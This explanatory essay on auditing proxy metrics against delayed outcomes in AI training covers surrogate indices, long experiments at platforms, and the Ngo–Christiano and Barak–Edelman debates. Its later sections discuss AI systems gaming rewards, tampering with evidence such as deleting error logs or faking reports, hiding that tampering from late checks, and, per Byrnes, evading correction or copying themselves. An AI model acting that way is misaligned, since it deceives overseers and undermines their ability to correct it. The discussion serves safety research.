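A simulation, an overseer's approval and a first guess at a reward all depend on a belief about how something visible today relates to an outcome months away. A developer can test that belief by giving two versions of a model to comparable users and checking later how they fared.

### An audit of the chatbot's ratings

Take the chatbot whose new policy raised helpful ratings from 50% to 80%. An audit of the ratings has five steps:

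1. The developer decides in advance what to measure and when, in this case whether users say on day 90 that they have solved their problem. As the analyses of Devin's code showed, choices made afterwards can decide the answer.
2. The developer freezes two checkpoints, one for the old policy and one for the new, and assigns users to them at random during the same weeks.
3. The developer records the ratings and writes down the difference they predict in solved problems. Here it is nine percentage points, 64% against 55%.
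4. After 30, 90 and 365 days, the developer contacts a random sample from each group, including people who never rated a reply and people who have stopped using the chatbot.
5. The developer compares the predicted difference with the actual one, which on day 90 is a loss of one point.

The 30-day answers give an early warning, and the 365-day answers show whether solved problems stayed solved. For a coding agent, the developer should assign each whole project to one checkpoint, because lines of code in the same project tend to change together.

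The number of users needed depends on the size of the difference. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d. For a yes-or-no outcome and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is about

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average share of users who solve their problem. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Finding the fall from 55% to 54% takes about 40,000 people per group. A change of five points takes about 1,600.

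Refuting the prediction takes far fewer people. The actual result is ten points away from the predicted one, and about 400 people per group would usually be enough to detect a gap that large, provided the prediction is precise. The developer would then know that the ratings had led to a wrong prediction, but not whether the new policy was slightly better or slightly worse than the old one.

These numbers refer to answers received, so if only half the people reply, the developer has to contact twice as many. People who reply may also differ from people who don't. If flattered users like the chatbot more and are more likely to answer its surveys, the comparison is no longer random. An average can also hide a group that did badly, as it did among the Kenyan entrepreneurs. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a score for how reliable an existing proxy is and a way to find the groups of users for whom it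 fails.

In a medium-sized audit, the 90-day result is informative but noisy. Chou proposes basing the decision on a weighted average of the effects on the proxy and the outcome. The proxy's weight shrinks as the experiment grows, and is larger if the proxy has tracked the outcome well in past experiments. The developer therefore needs data from a number of past experiments to set meaningful weights.

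### Why one policy change counts once

The full audit includes 80,000 people but measures the outcome of only one policy change. Policy-level validity is a claim about policy changes in general, so the relevant sample size is the number of checkpoint pairs compared. Doubling the number of users would make that one observation more precise without adding another.

A proxy that has matched the direction of the later outcome in ten comparisons out of ten could still, at 95% confidence, point the wrong way for a quarter of all policy changes. To bring that figure below 5%, the developer needs 59 correct comparisons in a row. These would take more than 14 years if run one after another at 90 days each, or require 4.7 million users if run at the same time with two groups of 40,000 people per comparison.

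A popular chatbot has that many users, but the developer also needs 59 different policy changes. A training run produces thousands of checkpoints, but neighbouring ones are nearly the same policy, so their outcomes differ very little. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Checkpoints from the same run also share a history. If the run has trained the model to flatter, every comparison of a late checkpoint with an early one will show the same fault, so 59 such comparisons provide little more evidence than one.

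Google had this problem with its advertising experiments. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), each data point was a study that usually lasted about three months, and the company had "extremely small data". Several studies tested similar changes, so a model fitted to some of them could look more accurate on the others than it would be on a new kind of change.

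*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. A company that wants to learn from experiments alone how to weight several early signals needs at least as many long experiments as signals, and many companies have too few. Netflix, which has more, used 123 past tests to make the case for a new proxy and has since computed that proxy for 257 tests, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, which would have provided only five comparisons.

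Sigerson and colleagues also warn of an error that makes a useless proxy look valid. Suppose a developer runs many audits in which both groups get the same checkpoint, so there is no true difference between them. By chance, one group will sometimes contain more of the people who rate replies helpful. Under the old policy, those people are 30 percentage points more likely to solve their problem, so a group with a helpful-rating rate one point higher will tend to have a solution rate 0.3 points higher. A plot of all the audits will show a clear relation between ratings and outcomes even though no policy changed, because it reproduces the association found across individual cases.

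The error shrinks as the groups grow. The developer can also remove it by splitting each audit's users into two random halves, then measuring the difference in ratings in one half and in outcomes in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so any remaining relation between ratings and outcomes comes from the policies.

### Combining several early signals

One early signal rarely captures everything a policy does. Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome. The method has two stages:

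1. In older data, where the late outcome is known, fit a formula that predicts it from the early signals.
2. In the new experiment, apply the formula to each person's early signals and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

If the formula is linear, the estimated effect is the sum of each signal's weight times its change. Suppose the chatbot's developer also records whether users ask the same question again within a week. In the old data, with the other signal held fixed, the chance that the problem was solved is 25 points higher when the user gives a helpful rating and 30 points lower when the user repeats the question. The flattering policy raises helpful ratings by 30 points and repeated questions by 25. The index therefore predicts no change (0.25 × 30 − 0.30 × 25 = 0), which is much closer to the actual one-point loss than the nine-point gain predicted from ratings alone.

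The method requires random assignment in the new experiment, the Prentice condition for all the signals taken together, and the same relation between signals and outcome in the old and new data. David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, gives an example of how the method can fail. Some young women always work, some never do, and some work only while they receive a wage subsidy. In older records, women employed at 23 are usually employed at 30. A subsidy raises employment at 23, so the index predicts more employment at 30. But the extra workers all belong to the group that works only with a subsidy, and for them a job at 23 is a poor predictor of a job at 30. Users who give a helpful rating only because the chatbot flattered them create the same problem.

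Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A trial in Riverside had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had employment records for the next nine years. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the late Riverside results and fitted the formula on 13,725 people in three other places, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments.

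| Quarters of early data | Effect so far, carried forward | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure. The index was also more precise, because a prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in standard error, but the standard errors they list, 0.6 points for the index and 1.2 for the direct measurement, imply a larger one.

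The test favoured the index in some ways. The early signals included employment itself, and the first six quarters made up a sixth of the nine-year average that the index had to predict. Without the late results, a researcher would not have known that six quarters were enough and three were too few. The assumption that Riverside resembled the other places also failed a direct test, since average employment was about one point lower in Riverside among people with the same early records and background. Without the Prentice condition, the data would have been consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

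Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The trials tested cash grants, deworming, psychotherapy and other programmes, and measured outcomes 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, they calculated the long-term effect from the late outcome, then hid that outcome and predicted the effect from earlier surveys, using a formula fitted on the control group.

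The index underestimated the effects by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. The average true effect was only 0.105, so the estimates were little more than half the size they should have been. The underestimate was greater for larger effects. On the average line fitted through the results, a true effect of 0.3 corresponded to an estimate of 0.09. The likely reasons are errors in the prediction formula and ways the programme affected the outcome that no survey question covered. But the index's estimates were more precise, with standard errors that were on average 52% of those from direct measurement.

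Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's effect. That works for a programme that helps people, but if estimates shrink towards zero in both directions, a harmful policy will look less harmful than it is. The researchers also found no sign that formulas that predicted individual outcomes better were less biased, so a developer can't show that the index is valid for judging policies by improving its predictions for individual users.

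The bias can also go the other way, so that the formula predicts too large an effect for a new treatment. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that in older data, early success may have attracted further investment. The formula then counts the gains from that investment as an effect of the early signal. With a chatbot, users who liked their first answer may have come back and got more help from later, better versions, and the index would attribute some of that help to the first rating.

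### Long experiments at online services

Online services have compared early and late results more often than anyone else, because they run thousands of experiments and can observe their users for months. The late outcomes they measure are mostly viewing, visits and revenue, so their records are better evidence of how well early signals predict later business results than of whether users were better off.

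In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported on 200 Netflix tests of recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days. The prediction and the measured result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. When the prediction favoured a launch, the 63-day result agreed in 79% of cases. The prediction never favoured launching a change that the 63-day result showed to be clearly harmful.

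The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched about 79% of the 63-day results. It also seems inconsistent with the finding that 86.5% of the predictions showed no clear effect. If two methods differ by 7.5 points in how often they show no clear effect, they can agree at most 92.5% of the time. The 63-day average also included the 14 days used for the predictions, so the two measures were not independent.

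The prediction identified 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the longer test. This trade-off was worthwhile for Netflix because it would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed improvements, and the shorter cycle allows up to 300% more.

The workshop's experts mostly agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs, and that published reports overstate how often this happens because reversals are more interesting. But reversals are more common with certain kinds of change, including changes to content quality, the closest counterpart to flattery. Facebook removed some of the quality rules from one group's news feed, including a rule against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube instead ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks,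 but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

A notification experiment that Meta described in 2022 shows why the length of a test matters. Facebook sent one group only the most relevant notifications. At first these users spent less time on the service than the control group, but after a year they spent more. A two-week test would have made the change look like a failure.

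Long tests provide little evidence of how well a proxy predicts large effects or harmful changes, which is where a developer most needs evidence. Companies usually stop a test early when the first results are very bad or very good, so few of these cases run to the end. A proxy that has performed well in long tests has mostly predicted modest improvements.

In studies published in 2015, Hohnhold and colleagues at Google measured how months of exposure to more or worse ads changed people's willingness to click. Seasonal changes and other updates to the system had larger effects than the one they wanted to measure, so they ended each experiment with a period in which both groups saw the same version. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what they had seen before.

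That design gives no result until the end, so they added another comparison. Every day, a new random sample of people who normally saw the old version got the new one for that day only. Comparing them with people who had seen the new version for months showed how behaviour changed over time. The change grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, although a short test could have suggested that more ads would bring in more money.

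A chatbot's developer could use the same design to find out whether using a new checkpoint for months makes people trust the chatbot less or rely on it more. The design would not show whether the nurse was right to retrain, because changing the chatbot doesn't change her career.

Companies also measure the cumulative effect of many changes over a longer time. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook does this with a holdout group, whose members see none of the changes under test. An AI developer could keep a small group of users on one old checkpoint for a year and compare them with other users. With a five-hour loop, the comparison would cover about 1,750 training cycles. It would still be only one observation and would not identify the cycle in which something went wrong. OpenAI had no holdout group for its faulty GPT-4o update.

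### Calibrating model-given ratings

Recent work uses a small number of better grades to correct those that a model gives. *PRECISE* (2026) uses a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, a model rates everything, people rate a small random sample, and the estimate is

average model rating + average of (human rating − model rating) in the sample

The second term removes the model's average error. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) instead matches the distribution of model scores to that of human scores, so a model score at the 80th percentile becomes the human score at the 80th percentile. This corrects scores that are too high overall, but it can't change which of two outputs the model scores higher.

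How well a simple correction works depends on what the model is grading. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that for most measures of a voice assistant's quality, the ratio of human to model scores was stable enough to use a single correction factor. Human and model scores diverged most on safety, and the study recommends that people check the safety scores.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, come closest to the audit described above. They treat the model's grade as a surrogate and a more expensive grade as the target. A formula f, learned from the old policy, turns cheap grades into predicted expensive ones. For every new policy, they collect a few expensive grades and test whether

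average of (expensive grade − f(cheap grade)) = 0

If the average difference between actual and predicted outcomes is clearly not zero, the developer has to refit the formula or avoid stating how good the new policy is. In the chatbot example, the average difference is −0.10, because the ratings predicted that 64% of users would solve their problem and only 54% did. If the developer knew the old relation between ratings and outcomes exactly, fewer than 200 users of the new policy would usually be enough to detect this difference. The randomly assigned group on the old policy is still useful, because it shows whether the relation changed with the policy or with the time of year.

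Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts and five policies. With expensive grades for only 5% of the outputs, they ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. Ordinary confidence intervals around the raw grades missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. The formula also worked for three new policies. It overstated the quality of a fourth, deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31, and the test detected this failure.

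They also tried reweighting the old policy's outputs, as is done to correct for stale data, instead of generating new ones. Even with stabilised weights, this method ranked 47% of pairs correctly, about the same as chance, because the old policy had rarely written the kind of answer that the new policies favoured.

The expensive grade in this experiment came from GPT-5 and was available immediately. In the other three studies, the better grade was a person's judgment of the output. None of the four studies calibrated a model's ratings against something that happened months later. The same arithmetic would work with 90-day outcomes, but every correction would describe a policy that is 90 days old. A grade is also most likely to go wrong when a policy has been trained to raise it, and none of Landesberg and Narayan's five policies had been trained to raise the cheap grade.

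### How long a successful check lasts

Elapsed time is a poor guide to how long a proxy stays valid once a developer trains on it. In the experiment with two reward models, gains on one stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. R1-Zero's training run got through that many graded attempts in about six hours. The models and methods differed, so six hours is not a general limit, but the comparison shows that a proxy could pass a 90-day audit and then fail within a day of further training.

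A proxy becomes less reliable over time even at companies that use it only to make decisions and never train on it. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index learned from old notification experiments goes out of date as the experiments change. One participant gave an example of how people can break a proxy on purpose. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity but removes the reason it predicted day-60 activity.

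Several signals that are available within hours or days would justify a new audit:

| Signal | Why the old audit may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| The proxy rises further than in any earlier comparison | The developer has no late outcomes for changes of that size |
| Early signals that used to move together separate, such as ratings and repeated questions | The policy may be raising one without the quality that used to raise both |
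| The policy has moved far from the last audited checkpoint | The same score may now come from different behaviour |
| The developer changes the reward, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up ratings | Training now selects for something new |
| New kinds of users or tasks arrive | The old relation may not hold for them |

The first results from an audit already under way take longer to arrive but provide more direct evidence. If the 30-day answers differ widely from what was predicted, the developer has reason to distrust the proxy two months before the main result.

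If the agent had always merged database tables in this way, none of the signals in the table would have revealed the fault, because the tests, the review and the agent's habits would all have looked normal. To catch such a fault, a developer needs to run audits on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. Starting one comparison a month and following each for 90 days would give twelve results a year, so 59 comparisons would take about five years. The latest result would always describe a model at least three months old.

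## Whether late outcomes should train the model or only test it

Suppose an audit finds after 90 days that a chatbot's advice left people worse off. The developer can train later versions on this result, so that such advice gets less reward, or use it only to test them. The choice would hardly matter if good behaviour learned from fast rewards carried over to slow tasks, because late audits would then find few faults to correct. AI safety researchers disagree about whether it does, and about whether to train on late results or only test with them.

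### Feedback for training and feedback for judging

In 2021, Richard Ngo and another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, debated Christiano's claim that trial and error tends to produce AI systems that pursue whatever people can easily measure. A system meant to reduce crime, for example, might reduce reported crime. Ngo doubted that developers could run enough trials on slow tasks to create such a bias. His argument has four premises:

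1. Developers will train models mostly on tasks with fast feedback, because they can't repeat slow tasks often enough.
2. The models will carry over a general motivation to follow instructions, which doesn't favour easily measured results.
3. People can judge a model in use by evidence that is too slow or expensive for training.
4. A model that never trained on that evidence won't have learned to game it.

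Conclusion: fast training can produce models that do well on slow tasks, and people will usually be able to tell if it hasn't.

For the furniture shop, the tests and the review are cheap enough to use in training, and the owner's experience nine months later can show whether the agent did a good job. Another participant in the debate suggested that developers can accept feedback that costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much for judging a model as for training it, because they have to collect it only once. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems.

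Christiano thought premise 1 underestimated developers, who have a strong incentive to train on longer periods because a plan to maximise someone's wealth over 100 minutes is nearly useless outside day trading. He considered 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans a realistic number to collect, and thought there was about a 50% chance that useful late outcomes would be too expensive for training. Ten thousand examples is about 0.2% of the number of graded attempts in R1-Zero's run, and the plans were made by people rather than by the model in training. The examples could still be enough to train a predictor of late outcomes that supplies fast rewards, an option Christiano also mentioned.

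He questioned premise 2 by asking whether a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes would fail at 1,000. If training covers everything from a second to a month, it already spans more than six orders of magnitude, and two years is only 24 times as long as a month. Ngo answered that the longer version of most tasks is a different task. Increasing a person's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing original research. Ngo allowed that prediction might be an exception.

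Each of them seems right about some tasks. Later repairs to Linux kernel fixes accumulate roughly with the logarithm of time, which fits Christiano's way of counting. The nurse's career doesn't fit it, because although she may have applied to law school a month after the advice, that is weak evidence about whether she will like practising law.

Christiano also doubted that models would learn to follow instructions, because they could instead learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two aims lead to nearly the same behaviour in training, and the length of a task gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Ngo thought following instructions was the more natural aim to learn, because the model reads instructions throughout training but may not have a concept of the rating until later. He described his intuitions as very fuzzy.

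Christiano pointed out one weakness in premise 4. Developers will try several training methods and keep the ones that do well on later measurements, so those measurements influence the model even if no reward includes them. Ngo considered this influence very weak because it is so slow. A comparison of the information used supports his view that it is weak. Choosing the best of eight models by their one-year results uses log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information from those results, whereas training on 10,000 pass-or-fail outcomes could use up to 10,000 bits.

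The other weakness is that a model can do misleadingly well on a measurement it never trained on, if that measurement has the same flaw as the training reward. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists correlated bias between training and evaluation signals as a risk for the field. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had this problem. A 90-day survey could have it too, if flattered users still overrate the chatbot's help three months later.

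### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

Developers have been lengthening their training tasks, as Christiano expected. *KLong* (2026), for example, trains an agent with time limits that rise from two hours to four and then six. Researchers have also tested directly how well skill carries over from short tasks to long ones.

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the number of actions required in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, while keeping the rules and reasoning the same. Longer tasks alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. Training went better when the model could take several actions in one turn or earn rewards for reaching subgoals, and models trained this way also did better on tasks longer than any they had practised. According to WisPaper's summary of the study,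 *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45.

A model can get better at long tasks by practising short ones, partly because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 that rises to 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues more generally that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

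The same arithmetic shows why developers can't easily start with long tasks. At p = 0.9, only about one attempt in 38,000 at a 100-step task succeeds. *h1* (2025) proves, in a simplified model, that starting with short problems and gradually lengthening them avoids the exponential growth in the number of attempts needed. However, the proof assumes that training on shorter problems doesn't improve the skill specific to each greater length, so it supports lengthening tasks step by step rather than training only on short ones.

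Carry-over can also fail completely. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, had models carry out a series of operations on tables, such as sorting rows or removing some of them. They trained the models on examples of the correct next step, without reinforcement learning. The results for their smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, were:

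| Training and display | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these tasks, all tables shown | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Trained on 4 steps, all tables shown | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Trained on 4 steps, only the relevant tables shown | – | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Trained on the same number of steps, all tables shown | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The model trained on four steps could do each operation in a long task but chose badly when it saw the contents of many tables. Hiding the irrelevant tables almost solved the problem, but this also gave the model a hint about which operation came next. Size may help, since a model with 27 billion weights completed 16 of 20 of the longest tasks with all tables shown and no training on those tasks. Nie and colleagues found a different pattern in a separate study with simulated science tasks, so the result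 may not apply widely.

All these experiments vary the task horizon, and a program can check every result immediately, so they provide little evidence about outcome delay. A Sudoku with 45 empty cells has the same rules as one with 25, whereas the shop's database was in trouble because the owner wanted something new. A Sudoku that needs a technique the model has never practised is a closer comparison, and WisPaper reports that the trained models struggled with such puzzles.

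### Easily checked tasks, and progress that nobody sees

Models are better at tasks that are easy to check than at tasks that are hard to check, so skill doesn't carry over freely from one to the other. In spring 2026, Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that when software tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas, models could complete tasks about 20 times as long as those they could complete in METR's standard set. He had expected them to be four times as long.

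Much of this gap may have little to do with training. Greenblatt thinks performance drops most when the agent can no longer easily check its own work, even if the developer still can and so can train on the task. Greenblatt expects only a somewhat further drop on tasks that nobody can easily check, which developers can't train on. That smaller drop favours carry-over from the tasks developers can train on to those they can't.

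But he finds models poor at judgment, by which he means making sensible choices in cases that aren't straightforward. He thinks their judgment is improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He also thinks it doesn't yet carry over well from one field to another, so in fields without much reinforcement learning it improves mainly through pre-training. The decision to merge the shop's tables depended on this kind of judgment. These are one researcher's impressions of models available by early 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

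Progress on hard-to-check tasks may be somewhat faster than it looks. In August 2026, another researcher described giving 12 models, released over about three years, the same task, which was to reproduce a published AI safety experiment. A correct program had to meet 14 requirements. When attempts were scored only as correct or incorrect, almost all failed until GPT-5, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the attempts were so far from correct that a grader would have had little basis for preferring one to another, and the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

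Models may therefore be getting better at judging database designs before anyone notices. The experiment doesn't show that they are, because it doesn't distinguish between skill carried over from other work and skill gained by training on similar programs. It also depended on a list of requirements written by someone who knew what a correct answer looked like, and the shop had no such list.

Ngo's argument covers motivation as well as skill, and Anthropic's evidence on motivation is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training directly on cases like those in the test also reduced misbehaviour on the test, but didn't improve the results of separate audits. Lindsey, of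 Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Good behaviour can therefore extend to very different tasks, but a developer can't count on this and still has to decide what to do with late faults.

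### The case for learning from late outcomes

Silver and Sutton would base the reward on real consequences, however long they take to appear. A model rewarded according to an expert's judgement of its actions before their results are known can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They give the example of an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago. It might have explained physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. They also want agents to keep learning across a long stream of experience, because an agent that starts afresh with each conversation can't adapt to what happened after the last one.

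Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs, many of them by human mathematicians, and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker returns a result almost at once. AlphaProof shows the value of learning from real results rather than opinions, but it doesn't show whether an agent can learn as well from results that take a year.

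Silver and Sutton suggest that a user state a goal, such as getting fitter, and that a neural network combine measurements like heart rate and steps taken into a score that serves as the reward. The network would then be adjusted based on the user's satisfaction, so people could gradually correct a bad reward before it did much damage. Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. They also see a possible safety benefit in slow outcomes, because waiting for real-world trials may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

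In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects to both the measurements and the corrections. An agent rewarded for the steps a user's fitness tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker.

Byrnes argues that correcting an agent by trial and error works only while the agent is too weak to plan around the correction. A more capable agent with the wrong aim would treat correction as an obstacle and hide its intentions. For some plans, such as copying itself to another computer, updating the reward afterward would be too late. Byrnes accepts that trial and error is a great approach today and will be for a while. His warning is about future agents that learn mainly from their own experience, not about current language models.

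### Penalising faults that people find later

Christiano made a related argument in 2022 that doesn't assume the agent starts with long-term aims. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software for its business. It can judge the code by reading it and the system's reasons, much as MONA's overseer approves each step by foresight. Or it can run the code and base the reward on what users and computers report in the first hour. Running the code is much more informative, so competition pushes companies towards it, but it also rewards software that deletes error logs or fakes user reports. When somebody notices months later, the company adds those cases to training as examples of what not to do.

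The argument runs as follows:

1. Rewards for early results sometimes reward tampering with the evidence.
2. People discover some of the tampering months later.
3. If the developer then penalises it, a model can avoid the penalty either by not tampering or by tampering in ways that nobody will discover.
4. To avoid discovery for months, a model has to take account of what happens months later.

Conclusion: training on late discoveries can produce models with longer-term aims that are better at hiding what they do.

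Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general rule. He illustrates the selection with a group of AI systems of which 95% have short-term aims and 5% long-term ones. The short-term systems tamper whenever it benefits them within the hour, while the long-term ones behave well because they expect somebody to check later. If the late check catches 90% of the tamperers and the developer discards them, 9.5 short-term and 5 long-term systems remain out of every 100, so the long-term share rises from 5% to 34%. A better late check makes this selection stronger, and one that catches 99% raises the long-term share to 84%.

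This illustration leaves out systems that don't tamper. Adding 50 of these to the original 100 makes the long-term share after the stricter check only about 9%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how common honest behaviour is before the penalties begin, which Christiano's reasoning doesn't establish. Training also changes one model gradually rather than selecting from a fixed group, though it can favour the same traits.

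Late outcomes are also safer to train on when the developer is waiting for a problem to cause obvious trouble than when the developer is waiting for someone to find it. The programmers noticed the trouble with the merged tables as soon as they had to build on them. An agent penalised for such trouble can avoid the penalty mainly by designing better databases. A security flaw or a false police tip can go unnoticed for as long as nobody looks, so a penalty that depends on somebody finding it also rewards an agent for making it harder to find.

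A critic in the discussion thought companies would avoid this trap, because hidden tampering hurts the company that uses the AI system and some of it would always be discovered. Christiano agreed that tampering would affect profits, but he expected this to make the problem worse, because companies can quickly train away any fault common enough to cost them money and would be tempted to stop once it was no longer visible. He roughly guessed a 40% chance that tampering with early measurements becomes a significant problem under current methods. He added that this would be good news in one respect, because researchers would have a concrete problem to work on.

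### Barak and Edelman's answer

Christiano was replying to Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, which argues that developers have little need to train AI systems for long-term aims. People can evaluate what engineers and software developers make on its own merits, but nobody can judge a chief executive's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's value to come from work like engineering and software development. They think the real world is too chaotic for superior intelligence to help much with plans over many years, and that short-term goals suit current training methods better.

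They also doubt that short-term training produces long-term aims by accident. Suppose a coding system writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low reward for it, and pass easily later. But if training maximises the reward for each task separately, it doesn't favour giving up reward now to get more later. They point to GPT-3, which learned to predict one token at a time. After about ten repetitions of "blah", another "blah" is very likely, so a model optimising for total accuracy might start repeating the word, but GPT-3 doesn't.

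Barak and Edelman answered Christiano by proposing to divide the work among AI systems. One system would suggest a feature and name a simple measure it will improve, such as the time a page takes to load. Others would write the code, test it and evaluate the result, each with its own short-term reward. Barak and Edelman would also keep training separate from use, so that a system's reward doesn't depend on what happens to its code after delivery. They think little would be lost, because a system learns most of its skills before it starts work. By their estimate, a worker takes in about two million tokens a year, so a trillion training tokens correspond to roughly 500,000 years at work (their essay gives five million, which seems to be a slip).

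This avoids the selection that worries Christiano, but only by leaving late outcomes out of the reward. The shop's database is software, but nobody could fully judge it on its merits when the agent delivered it. Barak and Edelman discuss a similar case in a footnote. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test a design's stability before anyone builds it. That works because engineers know what loads a bridge must carry, whereas nobody knew all the demands the shop's database would have to meet. Barak and Edelman accept that a system could learn to exploit an early test, but they expect standard techniques for limiting optimisation to deal with that.

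Christiano liked the division of labour and was fairly optimistic about it, but doubted how far it would go. He compared it to laypeople supervising the senior engineers who build Amazon, when the engineers care only about looking good that day. He argued that people usually get good results from experts because trust builds up over a long time. Rewarding the testing system for problems that turn up months later would bring back the long-term aims that the division was meant to avoid. He would have accepted a 75% chance that none of this becomes a problem, but thought 99% would be hard to defend. Barak and Edelman declined to give a probability.

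### What a check loses when it enters training

Once a developer trains a model on a late outcome, a good result on that outcome no longer shows whether the model has improved or has only learned to do well on that measurement. Kutasov and colleagues got a higher score by training on cases similar to the test, and without separate audits they could have mistaken that score for success.

Holding back some of the data solves only part of the problem. Suppose the chatbot's developer has 90-day answers from 80,000 users, trains the model on half the answers and tests it on the rest. The test will show if the model has learned accidental features of the users in the training half, but it won't show that flattered users wrongly say on day 90 that they solved a problem, because both halves contain the same error. To detect this error, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether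 a user who says a billing dispute is settled got the refund.

How a developer uses late outcomes also affects how independent they remain as a test of the model. A developer who only decides whether to release a model uses one bit of information from the audit, and can use similar audits many times before the decisions add up to much training. Studying a late fault and writing a new training task about it, as Cursor does in its slower outer loop, reduces independence more, because the next model will have practised on what the audit found. Putting every outcome into the reward reduces it the most.

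Late outcomes are too scarce for a developer to use them freely for both training and testing. Collecting enough comparisons to trust a proxy takes years, and comparisons that shape the reward no longer count as independent tests of it. Training on them could still be worthwhile if it prevents a serious, well-understood fault. But a developer who trains on the 90-day answers may have to wait for the 365-day answers to find out whether the training helped. If those go into the reward as well, the next independent check will take longer than a year.
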